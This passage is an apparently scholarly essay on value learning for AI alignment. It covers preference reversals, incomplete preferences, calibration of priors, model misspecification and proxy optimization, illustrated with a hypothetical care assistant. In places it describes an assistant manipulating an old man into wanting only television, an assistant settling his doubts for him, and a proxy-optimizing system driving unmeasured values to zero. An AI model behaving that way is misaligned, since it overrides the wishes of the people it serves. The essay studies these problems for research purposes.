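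Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen one bet over another all three times. He had priced the bet he chose at 400 points each time, and the one he rejected at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and his choices. If he would both buy and sell at those prices, someone could sell him the rejected bet for 550, let him swap it for the one he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then have neither bet and 150 fewer points.

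The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted the method. For *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics," but the reversals persisted. When participants chose the safer bet, their choices conflicted with their prices 56% of the time when no money depended on the answers, and 70% of the time when it did. Conflicts in the other direction occurred at most 13% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, had already found the pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, reproduced it while tracking eye movements and found that people looked more at the amounts when pricing a bet than when choosing between two.

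An AI system that learned from the student's choices would conclude that he prefers one bet, and a system that learned from his prices would conclude that he prefers the other. More data of the same kind would make each system more confident in its conclusion. The conclusion of a system that pooled both kinds of data would depend on how often it had asked each question.

The evidence that arbitrary numbers affect what people will pay is weaker. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball,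 so their prices were sensible relative to one another. The researchers called this combination coherent arbitrariness. But when Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation in 2012, they found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. A meta-analysis of 53 studies by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) estimates a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments. Irrelevant numbers probably shift what people will pay, but not enough to suggest that people have no values apart from the numbers they have just seen.

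### Is the mess only noise?

Defenders of stable preferences can accept all these results. On their view, a person has a definite preference, and the choices and prices are imperfect evidence of it. Random errors average out over many observations, and researchers can correct for a bias once they have identified it. If people overprice bets with large prizes, the student's choices are a better guide to the preference than the prices are.

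Markets seem to remove some of the bias. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) had people price bets by bidding in auctions, and after five rounds the bids mostly agreed with people's choices between the bets. Practice may reveal what people wanted all along. But Collins and James (2015) point out that the auctions also changed the task from an individual decision to a market one, so other people's bids may have influenced the result. They explain reversals by a combination of random choice and the way people give their answers. If they are right, noise alone doesn't explain reversals, and someone still has to decide which way of answering shows what a person wants.

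Some behavioral economists correct people's inconsistent preferences and evaluate policies by the corrected ones. Critics call this preference purification. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that it assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell. On that view, anyone whose choices vary with the setting at least sometimes acts against their own better judgment.

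Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, thinks purifiers have a better reply than the inner agent. They can say that purified preferences are the ones a person ought to have, and would have if she were rational. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rational people maximize expected utility, and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Consider three flats:

- C is small, with a medium commute, and close to nature.
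- D is medium-sized, with a short commute, and far from nature.
- E is large, with a long commute, and a medium distance from nature.

A person who compares flats by counting advantages will prefer D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings. Expected utility theory forbids this cycle. She can remove it by reversing any one of the three preferences, but each reversal puts a different flat at the top. The theory doesn't specify which preference to reverse, and her desires may not determine it either. Thoma calls it the precision fallacy to infer that people's welfare is already precise enough to measure because they ought to have precise preferences.

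Attitudes to risk can have the same gap. Many people would rather have €250 million for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of €1.25 billion, an 89% chance of €250 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of €1.25 billion to an 11% chance of €250 million. If they care only about money, expected utility theory rules out this combination. They could become consistent by taking more risk in the first case or less in the second, and Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact determines which change would be truer to them.

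In many parts of the welfare literature, the analyst supplies the missing precision. Thoma cites writers on "nudges", who tend to presume that consumers really prefer the healthier option, and a method for removing biases from risky choices that in effect imposes risk neutrality. A designer in the same position would probably resolve the old man's doubts in favor of safety, and might well believe she was only reporting what he wants.

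Thoma doesn't claim that every inconsistency comes from fuzziness. A diner who orders a dish because she misread the menu has made a mistake by her own standards, and correcting it doesn't impose anything on her. Many preferences are also stable across settings. Thoma sees two ways to measure welfare without the fallacy. The first is to leave gaps in the ranking. The framework of the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel does this by setting aside clear mistakes and ranking one option above another only if people choose it consistently. Bernheim argues that this still yields advice on some questions, including the default settings of pension plans. The second is to fill the gaps with something other than people's own attitudes, such as the value of health, and to stop presenting the result as simply what people want. Thoma regards the choice between the two as partly moral and political.

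### Several utility functions and no weights

A person whose preferences have gaps doesn't rank some options against each other, even as equals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedoms. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra hundred dollars a year in one of them would decide the matter. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that she doesn't rank the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in real choices, and conclude that a utility function at best approximates people's preferences.

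Some decision theorists think gaps are irrational because they expose a person to sure losses. Suppose she holds the secure country with the extra hundred dollars. She is willing to trade it for the democratic country, since she prefers neither. For the same reason, she is willing to trade that for the secure country without the hundred dollars, so she loses the money and gains nothing. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this reply, from Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, to show that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Thoma's argument doesn't need this reply, because Thoma grants that rationality requires complete preferences and still concludes that some people's welfare may be indeterminate.

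The natural way to represent such a person is by a set of utility functions with no weights. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how a system could learn one. In its example, a person has two utility functions, which give option x scores of 9.47 and 3.05, option y 9.10 and 8.88, and option z 7.25 and 1.79. Given x and z, she picks x, which scores higher on both. Given x and y, she keeps both, because each scores higher on one. A system that sees which options she keeps and rejects can recover the two functions, up to changes of scale that leave her choices the same.

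Most of the preference data used to train language models comes from annotators who must name the better of two answers and cannot say "neither". Benavoli and colleagues examine what happens if people respond to a forced choice by weighing their utility functions differently each time. Suppose one hotel beats another by 3 points on rest and loses to it by 2 on money. Alice picks the restful one whenever her weight on rest is above 40%. If that weight varies uniformly between 30% and 60%, she picks it two-thirds of the time. A system that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that she slightly prefers the restful hotel and makes many mistakes. It will then defer to her less, and a system that is certain of her utility function will never defer to her. If Alice is rational and can answer "neither", her choices no longer look erratic, and the system never rules out deferring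 to her as the worse option.

An option that is never ruled out need not be the best, and this limits the whole approach. In the population example, each of the three futures is best under some theory, so a set of theories without weights excludes none of them. It does exclude a future with 9 billion people at an average of 6, since all three theories rank 9 billion people at 7 above it. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that keeping several objectives only postpones the weighting. When the system acts, it has to use an implicit weighting, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which becomes impractical at scale. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there is no right weighting to discover.

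Spizzirri is right about the undecided cases but understates how much a set of utility functions can settle. Outcomes that all the functions rank the same way need no weights, and these may include most of the outcomes people worry about with powerful AI. The set also shows where the designer is choosing on someone's behalf, which a single average hides.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by aligning a system with the norms for its role, such as those for a good assistant, instead of with anyone's preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that norms can also conflict without a common measure. Norms for a carer would require the assistant both to respect the old man's wishes and to keep him safe, without settling which matters more when it can't do both. The paper also notes that a traveler's choice of Lisbon over Barcelona doesn't show whether she preferred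 Lisbon.

### Standards that a choice of weights could fail

If the weights are choices, calling them correct is a mistake, but some may still be better than others. A standard for judging them is useful only if some weights would fail it.

The most obvious standard is endorsement, where the person accepts the weights after seeing what they lead to. The person in Armstrong's example might recoil on learning that 45-15-40 selects 25 billion people at a wellbeing of 4, in which case the weights fail. Endorsement is less useful for choosing among the weights that pass. The student endorsed both his prices and his choices, though they conflicted, and the simulated person endorsed three different theories depending on the presentation. A stricter version would require the person to keep accepting the weights when someone else explains them, or explains them in a different order, but in fuzzy cases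 there may be no weights that pass.

Fairness between the candidates is another possibility. One test is whether each theory does at least as well as it would if a lottery picked the theory to follow, with chances of 45%, 15% and 40%. Average utilitarianism would score 0.35 from that lottery but gets 0 from the large future. Total utilitarianism would score 0.69 but gets 0.59 from the medium one. Both futures therefore fail, as does the small one, but a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the large future and a three-in-four chance of the medium one would pass. It is hard to say why anyone should care about passing this test, since a theory that a person might have held can't be wronged. The case for such a test is much stronger when the candidates are the values of different people, because those people can complain of unfair treatment.

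Armstrong himself emphasizes the rule that turns evidence into weights. He compares it to training a network to recognize dogs from labeled photographs. The photographs don't determine what counts as a dog in strange cases, so the network's builders settle that, partly by accident, through their choices about its design and data. He wants designers to state the properties a good extrapolation should have and use them to choose the rule.

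A weighting rule can fail a property that the designer requires, such as that listing the same theory twice should make no difference. Equal weighting fails this requirement, because entering two slightly different wordings of total utilitarianism raises the large future's score from 0.64 to 0.73 and lowers the medium one's from 0.70 to 0.67, which reverses the decision. Weights taken from the 100 simulations meet it, because the two wordings would share the same 45 runs.

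Publishing the rule before anyone sees what it selects would also make it harder for a designer to slip in her own preferences. Thoma similarly argues that economic analysts who fill gaps in people's preferences should do so openly and under democratic control. For one old man, this could be as simple as the assistant telling him which of his doubts it has settled and letting him settle them differently.

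## Judging a prior by how well it performs

People can judge a weather forecaster by whether it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecaster says 30%, without knowing whether the forecasts match some true chance of rain. A designer can likewise treat a prior over human values as good enough if an agent that uses it gets good results, whether or not there is any fact for the prior to match.

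Demski proposes a test of this kind in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* An agent passes, and is calibrated, if nobody can improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. The care assistant would fail if it had estimated 7.5 for each of a thousand clients and delivered 4.0 on average, because anyone could improve its estimates by replacing each 7.5 with 4.0.

If an agent's prior is correct, its results match its expectations on average, and no other way of using the evidence does better. Calibration requires the first of these to hold in the agent's record, so a calibrated agent satisfies it even if its prior matches nothing. Calibration doesn't ensure the second. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while the other always forecasts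 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

An agent's choices can also hide its mistakes. If 5% of men value independence most but the assistant's prior puts the share at 12%, it arranges light help. It correctly predicts that this will be worth 6, but it never finds out that full care would have been worth 7.5.

### Why a Bayesian expects to pass

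Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day after seeing how all the earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster is tested on a set of days chosen by any rule that doesn't use the weather on the day itself, such as "all the days when he said about 30%". Dawid proved that if the forecaster's beliefs obey the laws of probability, he must be certain that the gap between his average forecast and the share of rainy days will shrink to zero as the test days accumulate. He believes each day's error averages zero given everything he knew beforehand, so he can't expect the errors to build up in one direction. The proof also covers bounded quantities, such as temperatures or utilities that stay within fixed limits.

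The certainty is only the forecaster's own. In Dawid's example, the forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks the day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose the maximum is above it on 80% of days over many years. He knew the record so far each time he named a new temperature, and he still considered the chances even. To stay consistent, he has to dismiss the whole record as bad luck. He also can't correct his forecasts by, for example, treating his own 30% as 20%, because he would then be giving two probabilities to one event on the same information.

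Dawid wrote that this shook his confidence that consistency is always the right standard. He recommended that people treat their own probabilities like the output of a medical diagnosis program, which doctors modify or discard when its predictions go wrong. He admitted that the replacement might do no better. The statistician Joseph Kadane answered that a person with a complete set of beliefs has already decided how to respond to every possible record, so a bad record gives her no reason to start again. But Kadane thought that no one could write down such a complete set. A designer's prior over values will certainly be incomplete, which is a good reason to follow Dawid's advice.

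Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, objects that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance. An agent sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the string eventually repeats the same block forever. Suppose the agent is open-minded, so that whatever it has seen, some continuation would persuade it that the string repeats and another that it doesn't. Someone could show it repeating digits until it is persuaded, then irregular ones until it changes its mind, and so on without end. Belot shows that strings on which such an agent fails to reach the truth are typical, in a precise mathematical sense, even though the agent gives probability 0 to meeting one.

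Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that the worry largely disappears if we consider a large but finite number of observations. That may be enough to defend Bayesianism as an account of rational belief, but it gives the designer no reason to trust an agent just because the agent is sure that its estimates of human values will eventually be correct.

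### Calibration against any sequence

A forecaster can guarantee calibration rather than just expect it, but not with a rule that fixes each forecast in advance. Oakes (1985) showed that for any such rule, some pattern of weather makes the forecasts miscalibrated. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a simple example, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so the forecasts below 50% are too low and the rest are too high.

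Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that the forecaster can always succeed if he can randomize. This holds even if the weather depends on his method and his past forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on today's random draw. In the version that Foster and Hart describe, he chooses the odds so that today's error tends to offset earlier ones. Suppose there have been 6 more wet days than he forecast among the days when he said 40%, and 3 fewer among the days when he said 50%. He now says 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. Rain would worsen the 40% record or improve the 50% record, depending on which forecast he gives, and a dry day would do the reverse. At these odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains.

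Foster and Hart remark that this is hardly forecasting, since the forecaster makes no prediction about tomorrow and only repairs his record. It is also slow. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the error in general shrinks no faster than 1 divided by the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes at least a hundred times as many. Demski adds that extreme values, which the forecaster has rarely seen, remain a concern. An agent that searches hard for the highest expected utility will tend to end up among them.

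### Human judgment as the rain gauge

These results assume that the forecaster learns the next morning whether it rained. An agent that forecasts utility can only learn how much utility its choice delivered by asking people. Their answers are another imperfect measure of what they value, so Goodhart's law applies to them.

Suppose 12% of clients value independence most, but half of them tell the assistant out of politeness that full care suits them. Only 6% then report that full care was a mistake, and the assistant calibrates to that figure. It predicts a value of 10 − 50 × 0.06 = 7, and the clients' answers appear to confirm this. The actual value is 10 − 50 × 0.12 = 4, and more answers of the same kind would only make the assistant more confident in 7.

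One remedy is to check the agent on cases that people can judge well, such as the assigned houses in the Minecraft experiments. A designer could compare the assistant's promises about meals and visiting times with what clients later say. She could hope that a good record there carries over to larger questions, but she couldn't confirm it without feedback on those questions. Even with perfect feedback, checking for rare disasters is impractical, because she would need about 30,000 clients in a row without a disaster to be 95% confident that one strikes fewer than 1 in 10,000 clients.

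Waiting for a considered verdict helps with some decisions. Alice knows whether she enjoyed the hotel once she is home, and she may judge it more accurately a month later than at the front desk. The old man's case is harder because a month with a carer may change what he wants, and then his approval is partly a result of the care itself. If a decision is irreversible, the verdict comes too late to correct it. For choices that affect humanity as a whole, there may be only one case, so there would be no record to average over.

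Without feedback, even a Bayesian may not expect to be calibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems showing that a consistent person who doesn't learn the outcomes expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent of one another. A designer who judges a thousand clients by the same idea of what old people want can't regard her judgments as independent, because if the idea is wrong, she is probably wrong about many of the clients.

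Some subjectivists reject the test. Lad (1984), in *The calibration question*, argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. This view would suit decisions made only once, but it would leave the designer with no record to check.

### Error rates that hold under every prior

Statisticians have another way to do without a correct prior, which is to use methods whose error rate stays low whatever the truth is. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, distinguish two standards for a method that rules out some values of an unknown quantity. The method has Bayesian validity at the 5% level if it wrongly rules out the truth at most 5% of the time when the truth comes from the prior. It has frequentist validity if it wrongly rules out the truth at most 5% of the time for each possible truth taken separately. (Their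 definitions require this for every level, not only 5%.)

The frequentist standard implies the Bayesian one for every process that could generate the truth. If a process produces each value θ with probability P(θ), the overall error rate is

Σ_θ P(θ) × P(method rules out θ | θ is true).

This is an average of rates that are all at most 5%, so it is at most 5% too.

Suppose the assistant offers help five times. As before, the old man refuses each offer with probability 80% if he values independence most and 40% if he values comfort most. A designer gives independence a prior of 5% and rules out any hypothesis whose posterior falls below 5%. She then rules out independence after three refusals or fewer, which happens with 26% of men who value independence most. Under her own prior, she expects to make this mistake with only 1.3% of all clients. In a home where half the men value independence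 most, she makes it with 13% of all the men.

A more careful rule excludes independence only after at most one refusal, and comfort only after five refusals. It wrongly excludes the true hypothesis for at most about 1% of men in any home. But for about two thirds of the men it excludes neither hypothesis, and it gives the assistant no guidance on what to arrange for them.

Liu and colleagues ran simulations to see how much the difference matters. They generated datasets of 100 observations in which 3 or 10 variables influenced both the average and the spread of an outcome, with 512 datasets for each setting. The analyst could choose between a narrow prior and a very broad one. In the first scenario, the researchers drew the true coefficients from distributions that matched neither prior. In the second they fixed the coefficients, and in the third they drew them from the narrow prior.

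With 3 variables, ordinary Bayesian analysis performed acceptably in the first scenario and less well in the second. With 10, it ruled out the true set of coefficients too often in both. In the third scenario, the narrow prior was correct and kept errors to the stated rate, while the broad prior, which analysts often choose to be safe, did considerably worse on the full set of 10. The standard computation also failed to converge in as many as 150 of the 512 runs in one setting. The researchers' adjusted method kept to the stated rate in almost every setting. In a second simulation with a different statistical model, ordinary analysis mostly met the standard and was sometimes too cautious, so a wrong prior doesn't always do damage.

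The adjusted method may miss real effects more often, and it needs a correct model of how the data arise. For a prior over values, that is the behavior model. Liu and colleagues consider data models easier to check than priors, since an analyst can see how well they fit the data. That check fails for behavior models, because opposite wishes can produce the same behavior. The frequentist standard removes the need for a correct prior only if the behavior model is correct. It then does so even when there is a single fixed truth, which makes every prior with any doubt in it wrong.

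### Regret instead of a prior

A similar guarantee exists for actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game with no prior. A human and an assistant play many rounds. An arbitrary process fixes the human's preference for each round before the game starts, and the preference can change between rounds. Only the human sees it. In each round she acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

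The benchmark is the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight, where the human always signals a given preference in the same way and the assistant always responds to a given signal in the same way. Over T rounds, the algorithms earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that total, minus a term that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Leaving aside constants that depend on the number of available actions, the term comes to 0.1 points per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. If the human and assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the human tell the assistant which strategy to switch to, the term grows only as the square root of T, which is 0.01 points per round after 10,000 rounds. No efficient algorithm can improve on the 63% unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which complexity theorists generally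 doubt.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The human must know her preference exactly in every round and choose her actions with a particular learning algorithm, one that changes strategy seldom enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant also sees the actual reward after each round, and nobody can provide that feedback for deeper values.

The guarantee also fails if the preferences react to the play. With three possible preferences and only two signals, an opponent who watches the game can pick a preference each round that the players serve correctly at most half the time. The best fixed pair of strategies would have been right at least two thirds of the time, so the players score at least a sixth of a point per round less than that pair, however long they play. An assistant that persuades an old man to want nothing but television also makes his later preferences depend on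 its actions. He isn't trying to defeat it, so the loss may be smaller, but the guarantee no longer applies.

A bound like this removes the need for a correct prior. But the players may have to give up more than a third of the best achievable reward, and the bound is useless for a decision made only once.

### Sets of priors

A designer who can't choose between 5% and 12% can keep the whole range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens such a set of priors to a committee whose members each hold a precise prior and update it by Bayes' rule. Across the members, the expected utility of full care ranges from 4.0 to 7.5, while that of light help is always 6. A worst-case rule picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility, which is light help.

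If the true share of independent men lies anywhere in the set, the assistant will deliver at least that lowest figure on average. The designer still needs a correct prior, but it only has to be somewhere in the set. If 5% is correct, her caution has lowered the result by an average of 1.5 per client.

If she makes the set as wide as possible, with every prior between 0% and 100%, evidence never narrows the range. After 16 refusals in 20 offers, the priors that started low enough still give a very low probability that the man values independence most, while others make it nearly certain. The probabilities from the narrower set are nearly the same by then.

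Sets of priors have also done no better than a single prior in a simple test of average performance. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) discusses simulations in which players bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each of 1,000 games, a player sees four new tosses and then bets on heads, bets on tails or abstains. A player with a single prior that treated every bias as equally likely did at least as well as any other player tested, and better than the players with sets of priors. Feedback in this task is immediate and no single loss is catastrophic, so it doesn't test the situations in which people most want a worst-case rule.

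### Caution inside the mixture

With the widest possible set of priors, the worst-case rule ranks each option only by the lowest utility that any value hypothesis gives it. Suppose daily visits from a nurse would be worth 30 to a man if he values comfort and 5.9 if he values independence, while light help would be worth 6 either way. The rule chooses light help, which is worse by 24 if he values comfort and better by only 0.1 if he values independence.

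Armstrong criticizes worst-case rules in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, arguing that anyone who prefers one to a mixture should have a reason to expect it to work better. If the designer suspects, for example, that full care does some harm she hasn't counted, she can estimate how bad the harm might be and what she would give up to avoid it, and include both in the mixture. The mixture then becomes cautious but can still weigh that caution against other gains.

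Armstrong sketches a mixture that handles three kinds of variable: things people would trade against each other, essentials such as the existence of conscious minds, and things that become disastrous below some level. If the designer is somewhat wrong about how many variables of each kind matter, the agent's choices change little. If she leaves a variable out, or treats an essential as something to trade, Goodhart's law applies again. Armstrong doesn't claim to have fully proven the argument. He also allows that people may be too clever when they account for their own preferences, in which case a crude minimum could be safer in practice.

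His argument seems right when the designer can say what worries her. A commenter on the essay describes a case where that isn't enough. A driver has to cross a minefield laid by an opponent who wants her to hit a mine. In the simplest version there are two roads and one mine. If she assigns a probability to each road and takes the one she thinks safer, an opponent who knows her method can predict her choice and mine that road. If she tosses a coin, she hits the mine at most half the time, wherever it is. She finds this strategy by planning for the worst placement, as a worst-case rule requires.

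Armstrong could reply that she should put the opponent's reasoning into her prior, which would lead her to give each road 50%. But then either road has the same expected utility as tossing the coin, so the mixture gives her no reason to toss it. Tossing it protects her by making her unpredictable, as with the randomizing weather forecaster.

Nobody chose the old man's preferences to defeat his assistant, but a company that sells care services might well study the assistant and design its offers to look good under the assistant's prior. Demski thinks that agents facing such opponents need to randomize, and suggests quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of its options instead of always taking the best. This usually lowers the agent's expected utility, and the fraction should be larger when the agent is less sure of the utility function.

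## What happens when the true values are not among the candidates

Even if a designer widens the range of her probabilities, or has the agent pick at random from its better options, her list of candidates may still omit the true utility function. The guarantee treats the true function as a draw from the prior, so it covers only functions in the prior's support, the set of hypotheses the prior doesn't rule out. The assumption that the true function is in the support is called realizability, or the closed-world assumption.

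In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three situations, with M standing for the analyst's list of models:

- M-closed: one of the models on the list is true, and the analyst doesn't know which.
- M-complete: the analyst has a fuller account of the truth, but it is too unwieldy to use, so she works with a list of simpler models and judges them against it.
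- M-open: the truth isn't on the list, and the analyst can't write it down.

The office-supplies game is M-closed, because its rules set the value of a paperclip at θ, with θ between 0 and 1. A designer who knows the old man well but reduces her knowledge to two utility functions to suit the software is in the M-complete case. A prior over what humanity values is almost certainly M-open. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) uses "M-open" for every case in which the truth is not among the candidates. It notes that analysts who know their model is wrong often proceed as if it were right.

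A prior over values can miss a person's true values because none of its hypotheses includes something the person cares about. It can also miss them because no utility function represents them, as when a traveler neither prefers one of two countries nor considers them equally good. Even a prior that includes the right utility function can mislead if the model of how values lead to behavior is wrong.

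### More evidence, more confidence

A widower accepts help more readily than the old man. His assistant starts out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely. Either he values comfort most and refuses 10% of offers, or he values independence most and refuses 40%. In fact he cares most about his dog, which is afraid of strangers, and he refuses the 20% of offers that come on days when the dog is nervous.

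The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the evidence. If the true refusal rate is t and a hypothesis puts it at h, the divergence per offer is

t × ln(t/h) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − h)).

This comes to 0.044 for "comfort" and 0.092 for "independence". On average, each offer raises the logarithm of the odds on "comfort" by the difference, 0.047. Over 200 offers the total is 9.4, which multiplies the odds by about 12,000. Counting directly gives the same answer, because each of the 40 refusals divides the odds by 4 and each of the 160 acceptances multiplies them by 1.5.

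Full care is again worth 10 under "comfort" and −40 under "independence", and light help is worth 6 either way.

| Offers | Refusals | Probability of "comfort" | Full care | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 72% | −4.0 | Light help |
| 50 | 10 | 91% | 5.7 | Light help |
| 100 | 20 | 99.1% | 9.6 | Full care |
| 200 | 40 | 99.99% | 10.0 | Full care |

At first, the assistant's doubt protects the dog. After about 52 offers, the assistant brings a stranger into the house for the whole day and grows more certain that this is right.

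The probabilities don't reveal the problem because Bayes' rule rescales them to add up to 1, so they only compare the hypotheses with each other. A separate check would catch it here, since a man who refused 10% of offers would refuse 40 or more out of 200 less than once in 50,000 tries. Kelly and colleagues recommend this kind of check, which tests whether the fitted model can reproduce the main features of the data. But if the dog were nervous only one day in ten, the widower would refuse exactly as often as "comfort" predicts, and the assistant would pass the check without knowing anything about the dog.

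Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses in the support with the smallest divergence from the truth as evidence accumulates. A true hypothesis has zero divergence, so the agent finds it if it is in the support. Otherwise, the agent settles on the closest false hypothesis, which statisticians call the pseudo-true hypothesis.

When two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on either. Suppose a man refuses half of all offers, but the agent considers only refusal rates of 25% and 75%. Each refusal triples the odds on 75%, and each acceptance divides them by three. After 200 offers, the numbers of refusals and acceptances will typically differ by about 14, which shifts the odds by a factor of 3 to the power 14, or nearly 5 million. The agent is almost always sure of one of the false hypotheses,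 and it occasionally switches to the other.

In Berk's theorem, the "closest" hypothesis is the one that best predicts the evidence. Decisions based on it may still turn out much worse than decisions based on the truth. For example, "comfort" predicts the widower's refusals better than "independence" does, but it recommends the arrangement that is worse for his dog.

### Acting on the closest hypothesis

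Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian would be right to act on a pseudo-true value as if it were true. They study economic models in which several measurements should give the same value for one quantity but don't. They assume unlimited data to set aside sampling error.

Suppose the assistant has four ways of estimating what an hour of company is worth to the widower: his choices, his statements, his complaints, and his daughter's account. With unlimited data they give 2, 4, 5 and 9. The assistant models all four as measuring the same thing, which is wrong because they differ even with unlimited data. The best least-squares fit is their average, 5, which is the pseudo-true value.

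Andrews and colleagues show that a Bayesian will be sure of 5 if she believed from the start that the model's errors were negligible and that much larger errors were vanishingly unlikely compared with smaller ones. Even after the data show that the errors are large, she has to keep believing they are as small as the data allow. A slight change in her prior breaks the result. If she gives even a 0.1% probability to sizable errors, four readings as scattered as these will move nearly all her belief to that possibility, and she will be uncertain again. A prior with heavier tails, which makes large errors somewhat more likely, has the same effect.

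They also offer a more modest tool, an interval around the pseudo-true value that widens as the measurements disagree more. In the widower's case it is the ordinary 95% confidence interval for an average of four numbers, which runs from about 0.3 to 9.7. Before seeing the data, anyone whose prior belongs to a certain class should expect such an interval to contain the true value 95% of the time, however wrong the model is. A cap on the total error is less sensible because it gives a wider range when the measurements agree better. If the squared errors can add up to at most 30, readings of 2, 4, 5 and 9 leave a range from 4 to 6, while readings of 4, 5, 5 and 6 leave one from about 2.4 to 7.6.

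Under the priors in their class, errors average zero and favor no direction, which limits how well the tool works for values. If the widower is too polite to complain and his daughter repeats what he tells her, several errors point in the same direction. If all four sources agree on 5 because they all miss the same thing, the interval shrinks to a single point.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews ways to change the updating itself. He points out that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but that more data generally can't repair a misspecified model. The best-known remedy, tempered updating, raises the probability of the evidence to a power w below 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

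new weight = prior × (probability of the evidence)^w.

With w = 0.1, the widower's 200 offers count as 20. His assistant is 72% sure of "comfort" instead of 99.99%, so it stays with light help. But tempering doesn't change the order of the hypotheses, so the assistant still switches to full care, after about 520 offers instead of 52. Choosing w is also difficult. Many of the methods Jewson lists set w so that the stated uncertainty matches how much the estimate would vary between datasets. This variation doesn't include the distance between the pseudo-true value and the truth.

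Other remedies change which hypothesis the agent ends up favoring. In ordinary updating, the penalty for giving a low probability to something that happened grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A hypothesis that is right about the widower in every other way, but gives almost no probability to his refusing on a Sunday, can end up less probable than a much worse one because the assistant once misheard him as refusing. Some of the methods in Jewson's review cap this penalty, and others condition on data similar to what the analyst observed instead of on the exact data. These methods make the agent less sensitive to stray observations, but they can't select a hypothesis that isn't on the list.

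### A feature that no hypothesis mentions

The damage from a missing feature depends on how hard the agent optimizes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of attributes that a person wants more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that counts only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest level.

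The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has reached the state with the highest proxy value, but some attribute the proxy omits is still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute a little without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the original state did not have the highest proxy value.

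"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below 0, the system pushes those two up to about 7.1 each and the others down to 0, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy counts.

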